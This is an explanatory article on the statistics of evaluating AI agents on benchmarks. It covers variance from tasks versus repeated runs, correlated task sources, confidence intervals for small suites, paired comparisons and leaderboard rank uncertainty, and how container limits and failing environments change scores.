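A strong agent on an easy suite can be much steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for computer-use agents, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never, giving an ICC of 0.93. With a faster method of input and output, the same agent had mixed results on five tasks instead of two, and the ICC was about 0.83. Since a difference of three tasks can change the ICC this much, an ICC estimated from 50 tasks needs a wide margin of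 error.

Results are much less consistent when the agent has to hold a conversation. On *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the ICC for task completion was only 0.27 to 0.31, and results varied more between repeated attempts at the same scenario than between scenarios. So an ICC of 0.7 is a fair guess for a desktop or coding suite, but not for every kind of agent test.

ICCs are comparable only if they are calculated over the same kind of group. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) attribute about 54% of the variance in their scores to repeated runs of the same configuration, which would make the ICC 0.46. They grouped results by the agent's configuration, such as how much time it had or how large its model was, so this ICC can't be used to work out how many tasks a suite needs.

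### More tasks or more runs

Suppose a tester has a fixed number of runs, R = n × T. The within-task variance contributes W/R however the runs are divided, while the between-task contribution, B/n, shrinks as n grows. The score is therefore most precise when the tester runs as many different tasks as possible, once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by another 47%.

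This argument includes only the cost of running tasks. Building a new task costs far more than repeating an existing one. Testers using a finished suite can't add tasks, so once they have run every task, they can make the score more precise only by repeating them. Measures of consistency such as pass^k also require repeated runs.

The same paper also gives a simpler formula for the standard error, √(p × (1 − p) / (nT)), which treats all the runs as independent and so conflicts with this reasoning. For GPT-5 on the 86 questions of GAIA's level 2, with 64 runs each, that formula gives a margin of ±1.3 points. The interval in the paper's results is 44.9% to 63.5%, or ±9.3 points, which agrees with the variance decomposition. The decomposition is the better one to use, because the simple formula would make the result look seven times as precise as it is.

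Miller calculates how quickly the benefit of repeated runs shrinks when an agent's pass rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with a single run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds. Repeats would help less on most desktop suites, because their ICC is higher than the one third in this example.

He also explains why setting the temperature to 0 is a bad substitute for repeated runs, even where it does make a model's answers identical. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from a single run is exactly as imprecise as before, and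 averaging repeated runs no longer makes it more precise.

### When the choice of tasks doesn't matter

Some users care only about the tasks in the suite. A company might test an agent on the 60 procedures it wants to automate, a developer might check whether an update has broken anything on a fixed list, and another team might try to reproduce a published score. For them the tasks are not a sample, so B/n drops out and only W/(nT) remains. In the example with 369 tasks, the margin is ±2.2 points with one run and ±1.0 with five. Repeated runs help these users much more. Treating the 1,845 runs as independent gives ±1.8, which for these users is too wide rather than too narrow.

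*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same 80%, but their margins of error differ. Any claim that an agent "can use a computer", or will do as well on a customer's tasks, concerns generalized accuracy, so its margin of error has to include task-sampling noise.

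In an intermediate case, a tester saves money by running a random sample of a suite to estimate the score on the whole suite. If the tester runs n of the suite's N tasks, the between-task part is multiplied by 1 − n/N, because a fraction n/N of the suite has already been covered. Running 100 of the 369 tasks once gives a margin of ±7.1 points for the score on all 369, compared with ±7.8 for tasks in general.

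### Tasks that share a source

The calculations so far treat tasks as independent, but builders write many tasks for the same application, website or code repository, or fill in one template several times. An agent that cannot operate a certain date picker may fail every task that needs it, so ten such tasks provide less information about the agent than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose that each source supplies m tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same source. It is 0 if sharing a source makes no difference and 1 if tasks from one source always pass or fail together. The variance of the score then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

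design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If the 369 tasks came from 123 templates with three tasks each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The single-run margin would grow by a factor of √2, from ±4.1 to ±5.8 points, and the suite would be as informative as about 185 unrelated tasks.

Repeated runs pose the same problem on a smaller scale, with the task in place of the source and the ICC as ρ. Five runs per task at an ICC of 0.7 have a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The 1,845 runs are therefore equivalent to about 1,845 / 3.8 = 486 independent results, for which the coin-toss formula gives ±3.6 points, as in the table.

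ρ varies greatly with the kind of source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for two benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates, ρ was about 0.74 for the small model tested. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories, the median ρ across 129 publicly recorded agents was only 0.034. Much of that correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks, and the median fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for difficulty.

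A small ρ can still matter when each source supplies many tasks. SWE-bench Verified averages about 42 tasks per repository, so a ρ of 0.034 gives a design effect of about 2.4. Its 500 tasks therefore estimate an agent's performance on other repositories only as precisely as about 210 unrelated tasks would, and probably fewer, because the repositories differ greatly in size. If WebArena's 241 templates were as uniform as those of GSM-Symbolic, its 812 tasks would be equivalent to about 295 unrelated ones. That figure is only illustrative, because changing the product in a web search probably alters a task more than changing a number in a sum does.

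Qiu also measured how much less precise a small test is when its tasks come from few sources. A score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates, with 10 from each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was milder for SWE-bench, where taking 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave about as precise a score as 26 random ones. A small subset should therefore draw on as many sources as possible.

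Testers can correct an interval for shared sources in two ways. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated from the results. For every pair of tasks from the same source, the tester multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score, then divides the sum of these products by n² and adds it to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. The method needs a good number of sources. Qiu tested a bootstrap that works on the same principle by redrawing whole repositories. Its 95% intervals were right only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one.

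The alternative is to estimate ρ from other agents' results. Qiu used the public results of 10 earlier agents to predict how much less precise a concentrated SWE-bench test would be for the others. When the test used two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% for a typical agent, and results from three earlier agents predicted it nearly as well as results from ten. Without the 1 − n/N correction, the predictions were 25% to 35% too high, because a test that uses 8 of 10 eligible repositories has already covered most of them.

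This widening doesn't apply if the sources in the benchmark are the only ones of interest. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, treat the 15 applications in their phone benchmark, DigiWorld, as a fixed list because people selected them deliberately. They average the applications' scores and calculate the margin only from variation within each application. Their interval is valid for those 15 applications but doesn't cover how the agent would perform on others.

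### Variants of one task

Some benchmarks generate a fresh version of each task from a random seed, a number that determines the random choices. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, with 116 task templates for an emulated phone. A template might ask for a calendar event, and the benchmark uses the seed to choose the event's title, date and length and sets up the phone to match. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds.

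Ordinary run noise explains part of the difference between those scores, so Rawles and colleagues separated it from the effect of the seed on a selection of tasks. They ran each task 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different ones. Results varied more with different seeds, and the difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and editing a note. With the fixed seed, the agent seemed unable to do some tasks that it solved fairly often in other versions.

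Variants add a third part to the variance. Let V be the variance between versions of one template. With S versions of each template and T runs of each version,

variance of the score = B/n + V/(nS) + W/(nST),

where B now refers to differences between templates. A tester who repeats a single version leaves V/n untouched, however many runs there are. Using a new seed for every run reduces V and W together at no extra cost. Suppose that 0.032 of the between-task variance of 0.112 in the example came from the particular versions. Five runs with one seed would still give ±3.6 points, but five runs with five seeds would give ±3.2. The gain is modest because the differences between templates remain.

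Besides the wording of its tasks, DigiWorld varies their stored data, visual themes and starting screens, so its 387 templates can appear in more than 3.2 million combinations. D'Oro and colleagues used simulations based on its results to test which kinds of variation a confidence interval has to account for. When they resampled only the runs, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the combinations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the templates raised it to 95%.

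Variants also protect against memorised solutions, which can make a score less valid without affecting its margin of error. D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state. A script of about one megabyte repeated the recorded clicks and keystrokes without using any information from the screen. The script passed 71.1% of the tasks and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, where the starting state changed, the script passed 6.9% and the model 45.7%. An agent that has seen the tasks in training could gain some of the same advantage, although real agents don't work like the script.

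### Small suites and scores near 0% or 100%

The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks or the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, because the distribution is then lopsided. It fails most clearly when an agent passes every task. The estimated standard error is then √(1 × 0 / n) = 0, so the interval has no width, even though 20 passes out of 20 don't prove that the agent never fails.

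The interval is also misleading in less extreme cases, because its width depends on the observed score. If an agent scores close to 100% by luck, its interval is narrow even though the score is too high. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true pass rates. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. Ordinary bootstrapping had the same problem.

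They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from that rate and not from the score. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)),

where p is now the observed score. For 95 passes out of 100, the centre is 93.3% and the half-width 4.5 points, so the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. The usual method gives 90.7% to 99.3%. For 100 passes out of 100, the Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100%.

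The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and then updates on the results. After c passes and f failures, the true pass rate has a Beta(1 + c, 1 + f) probability distribution. For 95 passes and 5 failures that is Beta(96, 6), and its middle 95% also runs from about 88.8% to 97.8%. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

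When an agent scores 80% on 369 tasks, the choice of interval method hardly matters. The 95% Wilson interval is 75.6% to 83.8%, and the usual normal-approximation interval is 75.9% to 84.1%. Better methods such as Wilson's take no extra work, though, and they matter more as agents approach 100% on suites of about 100 tasks.

Neither replacement, in the form given here, corrects for shared sources or repeated runs. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own pass rate produced intervals of the right width. A rougher correction divides the number of results by the design effect before using the Wilson formula. If the 100 tasks came from 50 templates with two tasks each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1.5 and the 100 results would count as about 67 independent ones. The interval for a score of 95% would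 then run from 86.9% to 98.2%.

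## How large a gap between two agents must be to count

The difference between two agents' scores can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common check for overlap is too strict. At around 80% on 369 tasks, each score has a margin of about ±4 points, and the intervals separate only when the gap reaches about 8 points. But chance rarely pushes one score far up and the other far down at the same time. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only √2 times that of one score, so a gap of 5.8 points would be significant even if the agents had attempted different tasks. When they attempt the same tasks, a smaller gap can be enough.

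### Comparing agents task by task

Hard tasks tend to be hard for every agent. If a suite happens to contain many of them, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing two agents task by task. For agents A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance measures how strongly the two agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks. The larger it is, the less the gap depends on which tasks the builders chose.

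With pass-or-fail results, tasks that both agents pass or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. All the evidence comes from the tasks on which they disagree. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses this fact. If A alone passes b tasks and B alone passes c, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

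Suppose that, of 369 tasks, one agent alone solves 44 and the other alone solves 30. The gap is 14 tasks, or 3.8 points, and z is 14/√74 = 1.63. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10), so the gap is weak evidence of a difference. With 74 tasks solved by only one agent, the split would have to be at least 46 to 28, a gap of 4.9 points, to be significant.

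This formula approximates the coin tosses with a normal distribution. An exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives a p-value of about 0.13 here. It is safer when there are few disagreements.

McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each task, so it discards information when agents have attempted each task several times. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can compare the number of successes on each task, giving more weight to larger changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both tests in their OSWorld experiments. With clearer instructions, Kimi K2.5 passed a net nine more tasks in all three runs, a gain that was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon test did detect an improvement, because it also counts partial gains, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two.

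### The smallest gap a test can reliably detect

Let d be the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, and n the number of tasks. The gap between the scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(d/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, as in the earlier formula for the number of runs. This gives

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.8 × √(d/n).

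| Share of tasks on which the agents disagree | 100 tasks | 369 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 points | 4.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 20% | 12.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 15.3 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Without pairing, the gap must be about 8.2 points for 369 tasks at 80% success. A paired comparison would require the same gap if the agents disagreed on 32% of the tasks, which is the rate expected if their successes were unrelated (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they actually disagree on 20%, pairing reduces the required gap as much as adding 60% more tasks would, without running any extra tasks.

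The disagreement rate depends on how similar the agents are. *Terminal Agents* (2026) compares two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent, on the 300 coding tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With the same model in both, they disagreed on 23 tasks, or 7.7%. On the 110 game-engine coding tasks in *GameEngineBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 runs at two levels of reasoning effort disagreed on 15% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 26%.

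A small gap can therefore be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from video question answering. One kind of change to the model's input altered the verdict on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, so a 3.0-point gain from it was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another kind of change, which altered more verdicts.

Tasks that every agent passes add nothing to a comparison, so Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two that no longer separated models. The maintainers had already built version 3.0 partly because scores on the older version had bunched together.

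Very small suites have an additional limit, because an observed gap of fewer than six tasks can never be significant at the 5% level. Even when all m disagreements favour the same agent, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 0.0625 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) calculated this limit for benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, and simulated the minimum detectable difference using the agents' actual patterns of disagreement.

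| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap that can be significant | Gap detected 80% of the time | Pairs of runs not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 40% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 32% |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 22% |

Only the last column includes a correction for making many comparisons at once. On the 33 AssistantBench tasks, the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, less than the smallest gap that could be significant, so no two agents differed significantly.

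This lack of precision can matter to a buyer. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the highest-scoring run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but that gap was too small to rule out chance. The buyer would have to decide whether to pay five times as much without knowing whether the more expensive agent was really better.

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap grows quickly as the gap shrinks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task test has only a 7.9% chance of detecting a change that improves 5% of the tasks, and that 157 tasks would raise the chance to 80%. Those figures assume that the change makes no task worse. Detecting a 5-point gap between two agents that disagree on 20% of the tasks takes about 630 tasks.

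A comparison with too few tasks can also favour the wrong agent. If two agents get different results on 20% of 369 tasks, the one that is truly 2 points better will score lower about one time in five. Too few runs can cause the same problem. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents by their average over three runs, and the weaker of two combinations of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws of runs. The paper recommends choosing the size of a test based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

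### When repeated runs help a comparison

Most of the uncertainty in a single agent's score usually comes from the choice of tasks. When two agents are compared on the same tasks, much of that uncertainty cancels, and random variation between runs matters more.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined how much of each kind of noise remains. His all-pairs method calculates the standard error of the difference in scores between every pair of models on a test. When models answer each question several times, it also divides this error into run noise and task-sampling noise. Wang applied the method to more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. Plotting the results for a whole test shows whether one rule fits every pair and which pairs are exceptions.

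For many tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score:

standard error of (A − B) ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A reader who knows only the scores and the number of tasks can therefore use the single-run 95% margin for one agent as a rough estimate of the smallest significant gap between two agents. At 80% on 369 tasks, that margin is 4.1 points, and the minimum detectable difference is 5.8 points.

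Wang explains the rule with a model in which two agents have the same pass rate on any given task. Across tasks, these rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts many of them near 0% or 100%. Task difficulty then cancels out of the difference between the agents' scores, leaving only run noise, with a combined variance of p × (1 − p) per task. The model implies an ICC of 0.5. A suite with a higher ICC has less run noise, but real agents also differ in which tasks they do well on, and this adds variance.

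Wang found that run noise usually exceeded task-sampling noise in paired comparisons of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from task sampling was typically less than half that from run noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison at 50% success needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

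The largest effect came when Wang compared two training runs that began with the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, z was 1.7, which is not significant. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model, z rose to 3.5, a value so large that chance would produce it only about once in 2,000 comparisons. If all the noise had come from variation between runs, averaging five results would have multiplied z by √5, to 3.8, so very little of the noise came from the choice of tasks. However, the five versions were at slightly different stages of training, so this was not quite the same as running one agent five times.

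These results are compatible with the advice to prefer more tasks. Let D be the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' pass rates. It is small if the agents have the same strengths. With T runs of each of n tasks by each agent,

variance of the gap = D/n + (W_A + W_B)/(nT),

where W_A and W_B are the agents' within-task variances. As before, more runs reduce only the second term. The table uses the earlier example of 369 tasks, 80% success and an ICC of 0.7. The dissimilar agents have a D of 0.104, which makes them disagree on 20% of the tasks in a single run, and the similar ones have a D of 0.01.

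| Minimum detectable difference | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs | One run of 1,845 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar agents | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 4.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Two versions of one agent | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

In both rows, adding new tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. Once all the suite's tasks are in use, running each one five times nearly halves the minimum detectable difference for two versions of one agent and lowers it by about a fifth for dissimilar agents.

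In some paired comparisons, run noise matters less than differences in which tasks each agent does well on. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 public tasks based on published laboratory experiments. In each task, the agent ranks experiments by an outcome it cannot see, such as the yield of a reaction, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the true one. Tu and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in single-run scores to particular agents doing better on particular tasks, and 20% to run noise.

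From those shares, running each task five times would reduce the minimum detectable difference by about 12%. Running five times as many tasks once each, which takes the same number of runs, would reduce it by 55%. These results differ from Wang's SWE-bench example partly because most of these agents used models from different developers, while Wang compared two descendants of one model. The kind of task probably matters too, since run noise was also larger on MATH500, even though Wang compared different finished models there.

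One drawback of averaging is that enough repeats will make even a tiny true difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of a model that answers each question correctly 61% of the time and another that does so 60% of the time. A significance test can't determine whether that one-point difference matters.

### Failing to find a difference does not show equality

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In the example with 44 and 30 disagreements, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 8.3 points, which includes both zero and an advantage that would matter to many users.

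To show that two agents are practically equal, a tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval for the gap between their scores lies inside it. Srinivasan and Menzies tried this on SWE-bench Verified Mini with a margin of ±10 points and 90% intervals. Their test for a difference had failed to separate 40% of the pairs of agents, but only 4.8% of all pairs had an interval inside the margin. A narrower margin requires many more tasks. If two agents get different results on 20% of the tasks but have identical scores, showing that they are within 2 points of each other takes about 1,350 tasks.

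A comparison that finds no difference can still be useful if its interval is narrow. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum reasoning effort on the same 100 tasks. Maximum effort scored 0.022 lower, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, and the 95% interval ran from 0.074 lower to 0.031 higher. A gain of more than 0.031 from maximum effort is therefore unlikely, though either setting could still be better. Since maximum effort cost a median of 5.3 times as much per task, this supports choosing medium effort for this kind of work.

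### Comparing many agents at once

A leaderboard with 26 agents has 325 possible pairs. If all the agents were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 16 false differences on average. Analysts therefore use stricter thresholds when they make many comparisons.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false difference. It sorts the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no greater than 0.05/m, the next no greater than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That comparison and all the remaining ones count as unseparated. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It is designed to keep false differences to an average of 5% of those declared, so it suits a broad survey better than a claim about one particular pair.

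*GameEngineBench* applies Holm's correction to all 55 pairs of its 11 configurations. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort did not, while Opus solved five that Fable did not. This gap of 14.5 points has a p-value of about 0.0025, which would be convincing in a single planned comparison. But 27 pairs had smaller p-values, so the threshold for this pair was 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, and the pair counts as a tie. Only those 27 pairs differed significantly.

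*Science Prediction Universe* includ 13 configurations, which form 78 pairs. Tu and colleagues calculated minimum detectable differences at the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure, 0.05/78. This threshold raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 4.26 and gives minimum detectable differences of 0.115 to 0.266, depending on the pair. The highest average score was only 0.251 above the lowest. On a pass-or-fail suite with 20% disagreement, the same multiplier would raise the minimum detectable difference from 6.5 to 9.9 points for 369 tasks, and from 12.5 to 19.1 points for 100 tasks. A tester who is interested in only one pair can avoid this increase by choosing the pair before seeing the results.

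A small suite can fail to separate most agents with adjacent ranks, even with many repeated runs. The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 include 52,104 runs by 26 agents on 89 tasks. In a 2026 analysis of these results, a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together, could not separate 24 of the 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

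The same analysis could not separate 23% of all 325 pairs after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. That share is much lower because most pairs are several ranks apart and so have larger gaps. The leaderboard can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones but rarely shows which of two neighbours is better. Counting all 52,104 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide.

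Tasks from a common source can also create false differences between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. The remedy, as with a single score, is to treat the repository as the unit of analysis.

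### What a leaderboard can show in place of ranks

Many leaderboards print a margin beside each score, and readers need to know which errors it includes. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness at 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.1% ± 2.0. If this version has about as many tasks as version 2.0, run noise alone would produce margins of roughly that size. Including task-sampling noise would widen them to 6 or 7 points. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for leaving out task-sampling noise. Even margins that included both kinds of noise would not be enough to compare two agents, because the precision of the gap between their scores depends on how often one agent solves a task that the other fails.

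A benchmark can report groups of agents instead of individual ranks. The 13 configurations in *Science Prediction Universe* fall into a leading group of six, with scores from 0.393 to 0.478, and a trailing group of seven, with scores from 0.227 to 0.315. All 17 significant differences are between a configuration in the leading group and one in the trailing group. Tu and colleagues simulated 10,000 repetitions of the test by adding run noise to the scores. The leading six stayed ahead of the other seven in 98.6% of the simulations, but the exact order of all 13 recurred in only 0.1%. When they also redrew the tasks, the leading six stayed ahead in 69.2%, so the division into two groups is less certain for new tasks.

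Grouping agents by statistical ties can be awkward because agent A may tie with B, and B with C, even though A is significantly better than C. In *Science Prediction Universe*, GPT-6.1 Sol does not differ significantly from any other configuration, so only its average score places it in the trailing group.

Rank intervals avoid the need to divide agents into groups. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, construct them by counting the results of corrected paired tests. With K agents, and 1 as the top rank,

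best possible rank = 1 + number of agents significantly better

worst possible rank = K − number of agents significantly worse.

In *GameEngineBench*, seven of the ten other configurations are significantly worse than Claude Fable 5 and none is significantly better, so its rank interval is 1 to 4. This is more informative than "first place" because it shows that three other configurations might be as good or better.

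Some analysts instead resample the tasks many times and use the variation in an agent's rank to form a bootstrap interval. This fails when agents are truly tied, because every resample still puts them in some order. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for intervals based on paired tests.

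A rank interval also depends on whether the comparison is meant to hold only for the existing questions or also for new ones. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. When they treated every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation, they could distinguish the models clearly. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

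With enough data, even trivial differences produce separate ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a minimum that matters in practice, such as 2 points, rather than zero. This makes ties more common on a suite of a few hundred tasks. In the 369-task example with 20% disagreement, an observed gap must exceed about 4.6 points to differ significantly from zero, but about 6.6 points to be significantly greater than 2 by the same standard.

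## Failing environments, resource limits and harness differences

A statistical comparison of two agents assumes that both took the same test. In an executable benchmark, the test includes the machine the agent works on, its network connection and the servers that run the model. Any of these can fail or differ between testers, which can change whether the same agent passes a task.

### How an environment changes a verdict

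The software that manages a container may kill it if its programs exceed the memory limit even for an instant. Suppose an agent runs a build that needs 1.8 gigabytes of memory most of the time and 2.1 for one second. Under a strict 2-gigabyte limit, the container is killed and the task counts as a failure. On a system that allows brief spikes, the same commands succeed.

Time limits can have the same effect. If an agent needs 14 minutes when the model's servers are quiet and 16 when they are busy, its result under a 15-minute limit depends on when the test is run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions pass rates that changed with the time of day, probably for this reason, but gives no measurements.

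The company that hosts the model can also cause failures by refusing requests that arrive too quickly (a rate limit) or cutting off replies. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several companies that host the same open models. Some returned rate-limit errors, empty replies, or replies cut off before the advertised maximum length. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so the same model got different scores from different hosts.

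Websites cause further problems. A page may load so slowly that the agent's screenshot shows only half of it, or a login saved when the benchmark was built may have expired. In one failure that Dong and colleagues audited, an agent had to find a place to eat, but the search engine DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

Changes left by an earlier run can also make a later one fail. If one run puts a product in a shopping cart and nobody resets the shop, the next agent may order two products instead of one and fail. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older Windows workflows, avoids this by starting every run in a fresh virtual machine and discarding all changes after grading.

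Some environment faults occur on every attempt, which makes them look like a lack of ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a task in the cybersecurity benchmark Intercode that two agents failed in all ten attempts. One step was to download a file, but the virtual machine could not look up the website's address. The file opened in an ordinary browser.

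A broken environment can also raise a score. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task's broken environment left the checker with nothing to compare results against, so it accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A tester who looks for environment faults only among failed runs will miss such cases and bias the score upwards.

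### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic started studying resource limits because its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks in its runs were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, while the official leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

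In February 2026, Anthropic reported results from running the benchmark under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Every run used the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
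| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented false failures. Containers survived brief spikes in resource use, and the error rate fell by 3.7 points. The score rose by less because a run that avoids a crash doesn't necessarily pass. Anthropic concluded that most of the runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway.

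The overall scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. If half of the rescued runs had passed, the score would have risen by just under 2 points, which is close to the actual increase.

Raising the limit beyond three times the recommended resources made the tasks easier. Removing it cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had passed, more than 2 points of that gain must have had another source. Agents could now use previously impossible methods, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

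This can favour one agent over another, as in a task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing many Python data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Tight and generous limits are both valid, but their scores measure different things, because a tight limit rewards the second approach while a generous one lets both succeed.

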